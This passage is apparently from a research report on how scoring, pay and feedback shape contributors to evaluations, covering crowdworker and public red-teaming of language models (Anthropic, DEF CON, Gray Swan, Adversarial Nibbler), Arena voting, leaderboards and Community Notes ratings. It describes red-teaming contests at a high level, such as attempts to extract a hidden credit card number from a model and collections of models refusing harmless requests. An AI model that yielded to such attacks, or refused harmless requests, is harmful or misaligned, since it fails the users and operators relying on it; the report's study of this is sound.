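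The size of the reversal is less certain. The auditors used AI answers to help decide which questions were suspect, so they were more likely to flag questions on which models and the official answer disagreed. AI models also suggested some of the corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrected answers may still lean towards models' answers. Even so, we would expect this pattern from a filter that passes questions when models fail, because it will let wrong official answers through.

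### Crowdworkers paid by the batch

Some older evidence comes from Anthropic, which paid crowdworkers to attack its chatbots when chatbots were far less capable than they are now. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks collected from 324 people in the United States. Workers chose their own topics and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two replies. After each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4, but they received no verdict afterward.

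Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each batch of five conversations, whether or not their attacks succeeded. So finishing brought the quickest reward. Workers could complete at least two batches an hour, which allowed about six minutes per conversation and paid $15 to $19 an hour. A worker who reused an old attack and finished each conversation in three minutes would have doubled her hourly pay.

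Some workers reused their attacks, changing a few words in a template. Ganguli and colleagues linked this to paying by the task. This is plausible, but they did not test it by assigning some people to hourly pay. Seventeen workers from another marketplace earned $20 an hour, but that group was too small and recruited too differently for a fair comparison.

About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of over 600 each, compared with around 30 each for everyone else. Heavy contributors are often the most skilled, so this concentration doesn't necessarily lower the quality of individual attacks. But a developer who trains a model on the collection is mostly defending it against the kinds of attacks those 50 people tend to write.

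Volunteer contributions can be just as unequal. In a 2023 public contest to find faults in image generators, one person made about 37% of all submissions. This person was competing for recognition, not a payment per task, so payment by the batch can't be the only reason a few people dominate. Community Notes, which doesn't pay its contributors, also depends heavily on a small share of them.

The shortcuts have changed since 2022. Crowdworkers now use AI models to finish tasks faster, as Santy and colleagues note. Organisers could easily spot a template because the same sentences came back with small changes. A chatbot can write a hundred versions of one attack that share hardly a phrase, and a worker paid per task still has the same reason to submit them all.

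### Paying for variety

The organisers of the 2023 Adversarial Nibbler contest wrote a scoring rule to encourage contestants to find many different faults. Contestants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that made an image generator produce a harmful picture. After entering a prompt, they saw up to twelve images and could submit any they considered harmful. Five professional raters then judged each submission.

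Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler*, describe how the score worked. A contestant got 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, so one submission could earn between 0 and 1 point. The organisers added up these points and multiplied the total by a creativity score, which had six parts:

| What the contestant varied | Bonus |
|---|---|
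| Few near-duplicate prompts (under 5%) | 0.50 |
| Different meanings across prompts | 0.10 |
| Different meanings across plainer rewrites of the prompts | 0.10 |
| Different kinds of attack | 0.05 |
| Different kinds of harm | 0.05 |
| Different groups of people affected | 0.05 |

Quaye and colleagues do not state the multiplier for someone who earned no bonus. If it was 1, the six bonuses could raise it to 1.85.

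Suppose a contestant finds one idea that convinces four of the five raters, and submits it 20 times with small changes. She gets 20 × 0.8 = 16 points and no bonus. A second contestant submits 20 different ideas that convince three raters on average, for a raw total of 20 × 0.6 = 12 points. The bonus for avoiding near-duplicates is enough to put her ahead, with 18 points, and all six bonuses bring her total to 22.2.

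But in an evening, contestants can submit more slightly changed copies than new ideas. If a copy takes two minutes and a new idea takes six, a contestant with two hours can submit 60 copies, which score 48 points, or 20 new ideas, which score 22.2. Under this rule, repetition is the better choice whenever it earns more than 1.85 times as many raw points as new ideas in the same time.

A third contestant could outscore the one with 20 real ideas by submitting a single idea 20 times, in completely new words each time. The organisers detected near-duplicates by counting how many single-character changes would turn one prompt into another, so these submissions would pass, keep the 0.50 bonus and score 16 × 1.5 = 24 points. The largest bonus therefore rewarded different spelling, which is itself only a proxy for different ideas. The bonuses for kinds of attack and harm relied on contestants' own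 labels, so ticking a wider range of boxes would have helped too.

### Did the rule work?

Most contestants probably did not learn from the bonuses. Of the 88 people who submitted anything, half made three submissions or fewer, and only 25 had the five distinct prompts needed to qualify for the bonuses on wording and meaning. Twelve of those 25 kept their near-duplicates below 5%. Several bonuses also depended on how contestants compared with each other, so they could not work out their own multipliers during the contest.

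The rule also did not prevent one enthusiast from dominating. This person tried over 7,000 prompts and submitted 566 images, and Quaye and colleagues analysed only a random sample of these so that one person's habits would not distort their findings. The organisers did not run a round without the creativity score, so nobody knows whether the submissions would have been even more alike without it.

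Contestants saw the image first. We calculate from the raters' judgements that about 71% of submissions had an image that most raters did not call safe, but only about 31% also had a prompt that most raters called safe. Contestants therefore met the requirement they could see at once much more often than they met both. Quaye and colleagues do not give figures over time, so we cannot tell whether contestants improved after seeing their scores.

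The raters' verdict was also imperfect, particularly for stereotypes and bias. Contestants applied that label to 407 images, but at least three of the five raters applied it to only 3. For sexually explicit images, the numbers were 821 and 769. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people recognise stereotypes through their own background and experience, and they acknowledge that the 14 raters were probably less diverse than the contestants.

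Yet the organisers had opened the contest to the public partly to find harms that affect less represented groups and that ordinary testing misses. They awarded 0.2 points per rater, so harms that nearly everyone recognises earned the most points. Some images labelled as stereotypes may still have scored well, because raters could consider them unsafe for another reason. But a contestant guided by her score would have had good reason to give up on stereotypes and look for nudity.

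### Votes that nobody marks

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare AI models. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, but the visitor never learns whether her vote was right. For some requests, such as a birthday poem, it is hard to say what "right" would mean.

The models' names, shown after a vote, tell an evaluator little about whether she judged well. If she chose the more famous model, she may conclude that she did, although that model could have given the worse answer this time. After many votes, she might also come to recognise a favourite model's style and vote for it on sight. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare the same people's early and late votes.

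What the votes do show is a preference for a certain style. The basic model behind the site's ranking gives every AI model a strength and assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

A version that allows for style adds a term for the difference in presentation:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (A's style − B's style)

Here "style" can be the length of the answer or the number of headings, and c measures how strongly voters respond to it. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B. The basic model would rate A as stronger. But if A's answers are longer, and longer answers win 60% of votes between equally strong models, the second formula attributes A's whole advantage to length and rates the two models as equally strong.

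Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, three of the site's researchers, published an analysis of this kind in August 2024. They found that length mattered far more than headings, bold type or lists. When they adjusted for style, some small models with long, heavily formatted answers, including GPT-4o mini, dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. All these models are now out of date.

Some answers are longer because they include something useful, so a vote for a longer answer isn't always a mistake, and adjusting for length removes part of that advantage too. The style effect probably reflects a preference that voters brought to Arena and that nothing on the site corrected. They are less likely to have learned it there, since Arena gives them no reward for choosing long answers. AI developers, however, get a higher rank when voters like their models, so they may have learned that long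 answers win votes.

### The instructions come first

Contributors read the organiser's instructions before they get any signal about their work. Feffer and colleagues, whose review of red-teaming exercises appears earlier, also tested how much the wording of such instructions matters, using AI agents instead of people as the attackers.

They started with instructions from five real red-teaming exercises with human attackers, including ones by Anthropic, Gray Swan and UK AISI. They rewrote each for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. The lowest level named only the broad area, such as physical harm. The middle level narrowed this to loss of life, and the highest added one specific danger. The same AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, for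 22,500 attacks in all. Another AI model judged whether they had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks succeeded more often with |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | The lowest or highest level, compared with the middle |
| Length | Short or long instructions, compared with medium |
| Examples | Examples included |
| Definition of the harm | No explicit definition |

The attacker, its method and its settings stayed the same, so differences between versions of one instruction reflect the rewriting. The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker because these features came with the original five texts, which also differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the test with a more advanced model as both attacker and target.

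The results may not carry over to people, because AI agents don't get bored, hope for a prize or remember what worked in earlier sessions, and human contestants can ask the organiser to explain an unclear instruction. But the experiment makes it likely that equally skilled attackers in two exercises with different instructions will find different amounts of harm in the same AI system.

The success rate in this experiment is also a proxy. It measures how often attacks work, but a hundred successful attacks could all exploit the same weakness. An organiser who chose instructions by success rate would add examples and delete the definition of harm. With human contributors, both changes could backfire. Contributors might copy the examples, and if they have to wait a month for a verdict, the definition may be their only guide to what the organiser will count as valid.

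## Do leaderboards keep people working, and on what?

A live leaderboard shows contestants how they are doing long before the organiser announces the winners. In randomised student contests, it led people to submit several times as much work. But those contests lasted ten days, and hardly any research tracks contestants into later contests. Badges and streak counters also make some people more active, though part of the extra activity only keeps the count going.

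### Contests with and without a leaderboard

On the website Kaggle, teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data. Kaggle immediately scores each submission on one part of a hidden test set and posts the score publicly. It chooses the winner by scores on the rest of the test set, and keeps those scores secret until the contest ends. The public score is a very good proxy for the final score. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, found a correlation of 0.99 between the two, and the eventual winner ranked in the top three by public score in about 79% of contests.

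Lemus and Marshall also set up 44 small contests on Kaggle and randomly chose half of them to have a leaderboard. They assigned five students to each contest, 220 in total. The students had ten days to solve a simple prediction problem for a $50 gift card.

Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for contests without one (a difference of 31.6, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 45). About the same number of students took part in each kind of contest, so most of the difference came from each student submitting more, with an average of about 11 submissions per participant with a leaderboard and 2.4 without. The best score was also higher with a leaderboard, by 30% of the average best score.

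However, students in the other 22 contests got no feedback, not even their own scores, and people have little reason to keep trying if they can't tell whether they're improving. The experiment therefore shows that feedback kept people working, but not whether they needed to see their rivals' scores.

To isolate the effect of rivals' scores, Lemus and Marshall built a model of contestants' decisions from 57 large Kaggle contests, which averaged 894 teams and about $30,000 in prizes. In the model, when contestants could see only their own scores, submissions fell by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Strong contestants accounted for the drop. Weak contestants seemed to submit more when they couldn't see how far behind they were, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

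The leaderboard lowered the best score in about a fifth of the modelled contests. It helped more when a new submission took a lot of work relative to the prize, and when strong contestants' scores varied widely.

In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) studied a simpler contest in the laboratory, in which people pay for each random draw and the best draw wins. They predicted that in a contest with a fixed end date, a public leaderboard could reduce both the number of draws and the value of the winning draw, and their experiment largely supported this. Organisers therefore can't assume that a public leaderboard will increase effort.

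### Early ratings improve the work but thin the field

Logo contests can be used to compare early and late feedback. A company offers a few hundred dollars for the design it likes best and typically receives about 115 designs from 35 people. It can rate any design from one to five stars during the contest. Some designers see their first rating before they submit a second design, and others only afterwards.

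Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, compared the two groups in 4,294 contests:

| Rating of the first design | Second design was better, rating not yet seen | Second design was better, rating already seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 26% | 51% |
| 2 stars | 27% | 41% |
| 3 stars | 17% | 26% |
| 4 stars | 6% | 11% |

Gross did not randomly assign the ratings, and designers who wait for a rating before continuing may be more careful. As a check, he followed successive designs by the same person in the same contest. New ratings helped when they were at least as high as the rating of the designer's latest work. Learning that an earlier design had scored lower made no difference. Designers apparently gained more from learning what the company liked than what it disliked.

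Designers were also more likely to leave a contest after a low first rating. After one star, 69.5% submitted nothing more to that contest, compared with about 39% after four or five stars. Some would have stopped anyway, since the median designer submitted only two designs.

Early feedback can still be worthwhile even if it makes some designers quit. Out of 100 designers with a one-star rating, about 30 continue, and if 51% of them improve, the company gets about 16 better designs. If 26% improve without an early rating, about 60 of the 100 would have to continue to produce as many. This comparison is rough because designers who continue after one star may be unusually able.

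Gross explains quitting by what another design would add to a person's chance of winning. In his simplest model, each design has a weight for its quality, and a designer's chance is the weight of her own designs divided by the weight of all designs. Suppose the prize is $300 and she is considering one more design with a weight of 1:

| Weight of her designs | Weight of rivals' designs | Chance now | Chance with one more | Value of the increase |
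|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | $50 |
| 1 | 19 | 5% | 9.5% | $14 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 91% | $3 |

If a design takes $20 worth of her time, she should continue only in the first case. She would be wasting her effort if she were far behind, and would have little to gain if she were far ahead. In the records, too, designers were least likely to quit when their chance of winning was about 50%, and most likely to quit when it was close to 0% or 100%.

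Gross then used a fuller version of the model to simulate different feedback rules. Compared with rating no designs, rating every design reduced the total number but produced 5.5 times as many five-star designs. Letting designers see only their own ratings did better still, increasing both the total and the number of good designs. They could improve without learning that someone else was far ahead. Private ratings are a promising option for red-teaming contests, but this result comes from a simulation.

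Evidence from real contests is mixed on whether feedback reduces participation. In Gross's records, companies that rated every design attracted about 14 fewer designers than companies that rated none. *Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback* describes an experiment with six logo contests, in which designers received accurate daily ratings, random ratings or none. Participation was higher and designs were better on average with accurate ratings, but six contests are too few to settle the disagreement.

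Competition can also change the kind of work people submit. Gross (2018) found in *Creativity Under Fire* that as competition increased, designers tried original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier ones, but when it became heavy, they stopped submitting designs. A red-teaming organiser who wants varied attacks may therefore do better with a close contest than with one where nobody can catch the leader.

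### Badges and streaks

Badges give contributors a target without making them compete. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, awards badges for set amounts of activity. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues) found that people became more active as they approached a badge.

Later work suggests that most people don't respond much. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, studied 6,916 people who earned a badge for voting on 600 questions. They used a statistical model to compare each person's voting in the five weeks before and after the badge:

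- About 21% voted much more as the badge approached, by up to 15 extra votes a day, and then almost stopped.
- About 42% did not change.
- The other 37% fell somewhere in between.

Part of the rise that earlier studies reported is a statistical artefact. If someone's voting habits never change, and the number of votes required is large, her expected votes on the day she earns the badge are

mean daily votes + variance of daily votes ÷ mean daily votes

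Suppose a volunteer votes ten times on a random half of days and not at all on the others. Her mean is 5 votes a day and her variance is 25, so the formula gives 5 + 25/5 = 10 votes on the day she earns the badge, twice her average. This would happen even if she had never heard of the badge, because she can only cast her 600th vote on a day when she votes. Averaging many such people around their badge days produces a jump that looks like extra effort.

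The study does not include people who never earned the badge, and those who stopped voting on questions may have stayed active on the site in other ways. But Hoernle and colleagues also surveyed 70 users, and only 24% named badges among their reasons for taking part. The journal version of *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2022) gives a wider range for the share of people who respond, about 5% to 30%.

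Streak counters reward people for turning up every day. GitHub used to show how many days in a row each developer had contributed, but removed the counters without warning in May 2016. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, followed 433,138 developers through the change.

Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. Other things may have changed over that year, but streaks that started three weeks after the removal were also shorter than those that started three weeks before it.

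Some developers had evidently been contributing just enough to keep their counters going. Within streaks of at least 60 days, the share of days with a single contribution fell from 36% to 32% after the counters were removed. Weekend work also fell slightly. The total number of contributions did not fall. Figures from Moldon and colleagues imply that it was about 8% higher in the following year, although developers who had just joined may explain the increase.

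A streak counter for Community Notes might similarly lead some raters to give one hurried rating a day. With a badge for 600 ratings, a fifth of those who earn it might rate in a burst and then leave. Neither counter measures the quality of the ratings. These predictions are based on programmers, who also use such counters to impress employers, so the effect on note raters could well be weaker.

### How AI red-teaming contests run

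Organisers of AI red-teaming contests have published plenty about how much participants did, but they did not randomly vary the leaderboard or the scoring, so their figures don't show what caused that participation.

| Contest | Time available | People | Main measure of success | First verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 50 minutes per session | 2,244 | Points for completed tasks | Judges at the event |
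| Gray Swan and UK AISI, March–April 2025 | About a month | Nearly 2,000 | Number of successful breaks | Immediate, from AI judges |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, September 2025 | 10 days | 504 registered, 217 active | Tasks solved, out of 11 | Automatic, when a player captured a task's "flag" |

Contestants in the 2023 challenge at DEF CON used 156 laptops and had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 tasks as they could, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 passed. That is just over one pass per person, while the winner had 21. The three highest scorers each received a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

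Contestants spent most of their time on tasks where they could easily recognise success. They held 2,350 conversations to try to extract a hidden credit card number, but only 191 to test whether a model treated groups inconsistently by overcorrecting for a minority. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so ease of recognising success may explain only part of this.

Even the judges were sometimes unsure what counted as success. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a contestant whose task was to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another. The contestant got it to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this counted.

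The wider results took months. Later in August 2023, Alan Mislove of the White House's science office wrote that analysis was still under way and that the organisers would give the AI companies the data. The organisers had promised a public report for February 2024, and *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) quoted from it on 3 April, nearly eight months after the event. The report's summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), covers broad patterns across eight models, so a contestant could not learn from it what had happened to her own submission.

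Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, tried to report sooner by first publishing a short account of its contest, *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), and promising detailed findings later that year.

Gray Swan's contest lasted much longer than a DEF CON session and gave faster verdicts. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that there were nearly 2,000 entrants. According to Gray Swan (2025), they made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. That is an average of about 900 attempts per entrant, with one in every 29 succeeding. Individual entrants probably differed widely from the average.

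Gray Swan paid cash prizes to 161 of those entrants, or about 8%, and the ten highest-ranked received 31% of the prize money. The published totals don't show how long anyone stayed, but if the entrants who won nothing kept trying for weeks, instant verdicts and enjoyment of the puzzle may have mattered as much as prizes.

### Completing a contest and coming back

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that the median active player in the HackerOne and Hack The Box event solved 10 of the 11 tasks, and that 72 players solved them all. These results may suggest that players were highly persistent.

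The count of active participants includes only people who solved at least one task. The other 287 registrants include people who never turned up and people who tried, failed and gave up. Those who gave up are the group that matters to an organiser worried about attrition. Among all registrants, the median number of tasks solved is zero.

Among the players who remained, all 124 who solved at least ten tasks tried the final one, compared with 46 of the 93 who solved fewer. Early success may have encouraged people to continue, but it is just as likely that skilled players solved more tasks and had more reason to try the hardest one.

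Even a perfect completion rate would be weak evidence of retention over months. Half of the active players solved their first task within about 20 minutes of opening one, so solving ten may take only a few evenings. The players also knew that the event would end after ten days.

Lemus and Marshall found that 63% of the teams that scored in the top quarter of any of the 57 Kaggle contests took part in more than one contest. This share is high, but it counts returns after any length of time, so it does not measure how many teams returned within a year. It also leaves out lower-scoring teams, which had more reason to leave. Regulars are likely to be overrepresented, because a team that enters many contests has more chances to reach the top quarter in one.

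Gray Swan's later contest had 464 participants, far fewer than the nearly 2,000 in spring 2025, but these totals don't show how many people took part in both. The spring rules allowed each person only one registration, so Gray Swan should be able to count them from its own records. The most useful figure would be how many of those who made an attempt, including those who never succeeded, entered another contest within six months or a year.

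Gray Swan carried over winnings below $100, which also gave some people a financial reason to return. An entrant with $60 might come back to win enough to be paid, or she might decide not to spend more time working for an organiser who hadn't paid her.

### What different scoring rules reward

Contest organisers can reward the number of successes, the first success, new kinds of flaws or the severity of what people find. The effects below are predictions from the contest research and how the rules work, not results from randomised tests on red teamers.

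| What earns the reward | Behaviour it encourages | Who is likely to give up | Speed of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successes | Many quick attacks on easy targets | People with little time, or who prefer one hard problem | Seconds, if an automatic judge can decide |
| First success | Starting early and working fast | Anyone still working on a target when a rival gets there | Seconds, unless somebody appeals |
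| New kinds of flaws | Trying unfamiliar ideas | People who can't find out what others have already submitted | Slower, because someone must compare findings |
| Most severe flaws | Spending longer on fewer, more harmful failures | Beginners, and people who think the judges underrated their work | Usually slowest, because experts must judge the harm |

Gray Swan's 2025 prizes mostly rewarded the number of breaks, with $131,000 of the $171,800 set aside for rankings by total breaks and for payments per break. To discourage repetition, it counted only one break per entrant for each target, meaning a particular harmful behaviour in a particular model. This gave entrants a reason to cover many targets, but no reason to look for a second weakness in a target they had already broken.

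The rule also failed to separate the best entrants. The top five all finished with 924 breaks, close to the 968 possible combinations of 22 models and 44 behaviours, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. They had probably run out of targets, and any further discoveries would have earned them nothing on that leaderboard.

A prize for the first success gives people less reason to continue once someone else has won it. Gray Swan offered $300 to the first person to make a given model fail on all of a week's target behaviours. An entrant who had managed eight out of nine when someone else completed the set could no longer win that prize, so she had the same reason to stop as a logo designer with no realistic chance of winning.

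New targets and separate prizes can bring such people back into contention. Gray Swan released its targets in four waves, partly to give latecomers a chance, and offered prizes for each of the first three waves as well as overall. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) found, using both a model and a randomised trial, that contests can produce better results when prizes depend on how the contest unfolds rather than only on the final ranking. Weekly waves follow a calendar rather than how the contest is going, so the finding supports them only indirectly.

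Rewarding new kinds of flaws should produce more useful variety, as long as contestants know what counts as new. Adversarial Nibbler's creativity score did not make this clear during the contest. Gray Swan used a simpler rule for a small part of its prize money. It paid $500 each to the 20 people who submitted the most examples of models refusing harmless requests, and required each person's examples to be "meaningfully distinct".

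Severity comes closest to what an organiser usually wants, since one dangerous failure can matter more than a hundred trivial ones. But contestants can't easily predict how severe the judges will consider a flaw, and bug hunters often complain that companies downgrade their findings. OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming contest on Kaggle offered $500,000, and a panel of experts from OpenAI and other AI laboratories chose the winners. A panel can recognise an important flaw that an automatic count would treat like any other, but contestants have to wait for its decision. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a similar change at DEF CON in 2024, when it asked for reports of flaws missing from a model's documentation.

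Small details of the scoring rules can also affect what people submit. GSMA ranks contestants by the number of tasks they complete and does not penalise failed attempts, which encourages people to experiment. But it breaks ties by the share of submissions that succeeded, so a contestant near the top may hold back an unusual attack that the judges might reject, even though it could reveal something new.

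An organiser can also combine rules so that people with different strengths have something to aim for. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the entrant who finished fourth by number of breaks won the most money, $9,262 compared with $7,332 for the entrant who finished first, because the other prizes rewarded different things.

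## What happens when raters are scored by agreement with the eventual outcome?

A contest organiser can count successful attacks, but X has no set of correct answers to check Community Notes ratings against. It judges raters by whether they agreed with the status each note eventually reached, a method known as consensus scoring. Without some kind of record, people who rate carelessly or in organised groups could keep good notes hidden, and this one lets X give less weight to raters who often disagree with the outcome. But raters vote before the outcome is known, so a contributor who wants a good score has to predict what other people will decide, which may differ from what she thinks of the note.

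### What raises and lowers a score

Twitter introduced two scores, Rating Impact and Writing Impact, in September 2022, when the program was still called Birdwatch. Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a Rating Impact of zero and could write notes once they reached five. Contributors earn points when they rate a note before it has a status and their rating matches the status it later gets. They lose points if the note gets the opposite status, according to the company's explanation in Social Media Today.

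Writing Impact depends on what happens to a contributor's own notes. It affects who may keep writing notes and whom X notifies when many users want a note on a post (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*).

An additional score determines whose ratings count. An older page of the program's documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives the formula as

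rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) ÷ t

Here, t is the number of qualifying ratings, s is how many matched the final status, and h is how often the rater approved of a note that others overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. X leaves a rater out of its second round of scoring if the result is below 0.66. Someone with seven matches out of ten scores 0.7 and stays in. If she once approved of an abusive note, she needs at least 30 qualifying ratings to reach 0.66, even if all of them match.

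| Score | Goes up | Goes down | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Impact | An early rating matches the later status | An early rating is the opposite of the later status | Permission to write notes, at a score of 5 |
| Writing Impact | Her note reaches "helpful" | Her note reaches "not helpful" | Notification of requests for notes; she can't write if at least three of her last five notes were "not helpful" |
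| Rater helpfulness | A larger share of matches | Mismatches, and approval of abusive notes | Whether her ratings count in the second round |

A rating qualifies for the third score only if the contributor makes it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's first verdict. X publishes all ratings after 48 hours, so without this rule contributors could look up the result and copy it. Even with it, they can still guess the result and rate to match.

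Raters can pass by guessing. About 73% of the notes that got a verdict were "helpful", according to the figures from Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues given earlier. A contributor who called every note helpful without reading it would match the verdict about that often, which is enough to pass the 0.66 limit as long as the notes she rated were typical and none of them was abusive.

Notes that never get a verdict don't affect these scores, so a contributor who cares about her score has a reason to avoid posts on which the two sides are unlikely to agree, even if she would have rated them honestly. X tries to steer contributors towards undecided notes. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab, visible only to contributors, with ten posts whose notes need more ratings. But a contributor can still choose the posts on which agreement seems likely.

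Contributors differ in how much they care about their scores. One volunteer interviewed for *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024) said they made reusable templates for common false claims but weren't sure how many they had shared, because they were "kind of competitive" about their score. Another was less interested in scores than in how many people saw the notes. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters find it satisfying when a note they rated is published, and that this could improve retention. Consensus scoring might therefore keep some people contributing while also changing how they rate.

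### Rating as forecasting

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, turned this problem into a model. They assume that a rater loses something by reporting a view she doesn't hold, and also loses something by disagreeing with the outcome she expects. Both losses grow with the square of the distance:

loss = ρ × (report − own view)² + (1 − ρ) × (report − expected outcome)²

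The weight ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much her own view matters to her report. The loss is smallest when

report = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

Suppose ρ is 0.6. A rater thinks a note deserves 0.2 on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), but she expects it to end up at 0.8. Her report will be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. On X she has to choose between 0, 0.5 and 1. If she picks the nearest, 0.5, she rates the note "somewhat helpful", though she would have chosen "not helpful" based on her own view.

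If she had expected an outcome of 0.2, she would have reported exactly what she thought. The score distorts the ratings of people who expect to disagree with the outcome, whose independent opinion the organiser most needs. When enough raters adjust their ratings toward the outcome they expect, X's formula no longer recovers how helpful a note is, even with unlimited ratings. These adjustments also make the minority look smaller. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that people slightly on the minority side can appear to belong to the majority.

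The model assumes that contributors rely less on their own view (a lower ρ) as a note becomes more controversial, because they feel more pressure to anticipate the outcome. This could be wrong, since X rarely reaches a verdict on the most divisive notes, and without a verdict there is no penalty for disagreeing. The model also assumes that every rater gives a rating, but a real contributor who fears a mismatch can skip the note.

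The outcome that raters have to forecast may depend on surprisingly few people, so a rater who learns to predict it may partly be learning to predict a small group of very active raters. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran X's formula without a small fraction of these active raters, a substantially different set of notes appeared.

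### What changed around October 2022

To look for conformity in practice, Alimohammadi and colleagues reran X's published code week by week on the ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and recovered each rater's viewpoint. They split the data at 1 October 2022, shortly after Rating Impact began.

Raters on the minority side moved towards the centre. Their average distance from it fell from 0.522 to 0.413, and their share of all raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%.

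Contributors' viewpoints also became less predictive of their ratings. Among 1,202 contributors active both before and after the change, the rank correlation between their actual ratings and the part of X's formula that captures shared viewpoint fell from 0.792 to 0.525. To check whether chance could explain the fall, the researchers shuffled ratings between the two periods 1,000 times, and very few shuffles produced a fall that large.

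The third change concerned topics. National politics, the war in Ukraine and Covid counted as controversial, along with the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo. The researchers counted how often a post's first note ended as "helpful":

| Topic | Before October | After October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 6.1% | 12.6% | +6.5 points |
| Other | 6.2% | 19.9% | +13.7 points |

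Comparing only the twelve weeks on each side of the change, the gap between the two groups widened by an estimated 8.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 16.1. In the following three months, the gap was 11.9 points wider than before the change.

Minority raters also moved away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. But their weekly number of ratings rose by about 14% relative to the others, although the range of uncertainty just includes no change. If the new score discouraged them, they seem to have switched to safer subjects rather than quit.

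### Other explanations for the same changes

Twitter changed several things that autumn. It relaxed the definition of a helpful note around the time it introduced Rating Impact, as Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The looser definition is presumably why more notes succeeded on both kinds of topic. Their comparison is meant to cancel out anything that affected both groups, but it works only if the looser definition would have helped both by the same number of points.

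Lowering the standard could easily have helped one group of notes more than the other. Suppose 14 in every 100 notes on ordinary topics had fallen just short of the old standard, compared with 6 in every 100 on controversial topics. The lower standard would then widen the gap between their publication rates by 8 percentage points, even if nobody rated differently. This is plausible because a note that both sides mildly like is more likely to fall just short of a threshold than one that half the raters hate.

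Sorting the notes by estimated viewpoint instead of topic provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers called the fifth of notes with the most extreme viewpoints controversial. The success rate of these notes fell from 14.3% to 8.0%, while that of the others rose from 13.1% to 26.5%. A looser rule could not by itself make any group less successful. But the 14.3% figure is very uncertain, with an interval from about 7% to 33%, so the fall may be partly or wholly due to chance.

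New contributors were also joining. In its September announcement, Twitter said it would admit larger groups of contributors more often and show notes to more users. Notes became visible to everyone in the United States in early October (Poynter, 2022), a few weeks before the midterm elections. Alimohammadi and colleagues tried to account for the new arrivals by comparing existing contributors with those who joined between October and January. Existing contributors shifted towards the majority over those months, while newcomers hardly moved.

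That comparison has two problems. First, X's formula places raters relative to one another. About half of the newcomers were on the minority side, compared with about 31% of existing contributors, so their arrival could have changed the whole scale and made existing raters look more moderate even if they rated as before. Second, the size of the shift depends on the version of X's code. The share of existing contributors on the minority side fell by 6.6 percentage points with the 2022 version but by only 3.0 with a 2025 version.

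The timing also weakens the case that contributors conformed to keep their writing rights. Existing contributors could write without a Rating Impact of five until 21 December, according to the official post quoted by BGR. So for most of the autumn, the people whose ratings changed were not the ones who needed the points, though some may have wanted a high score anyway or expected the rule to apply to them later.

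X also seems to have been comparing ratings with outcomes well before September, because the documentation's rules for rater helpfulness treat notes written before 18 May 2022 differently from those written after. If so, the change in October strengthened an existing incentive.

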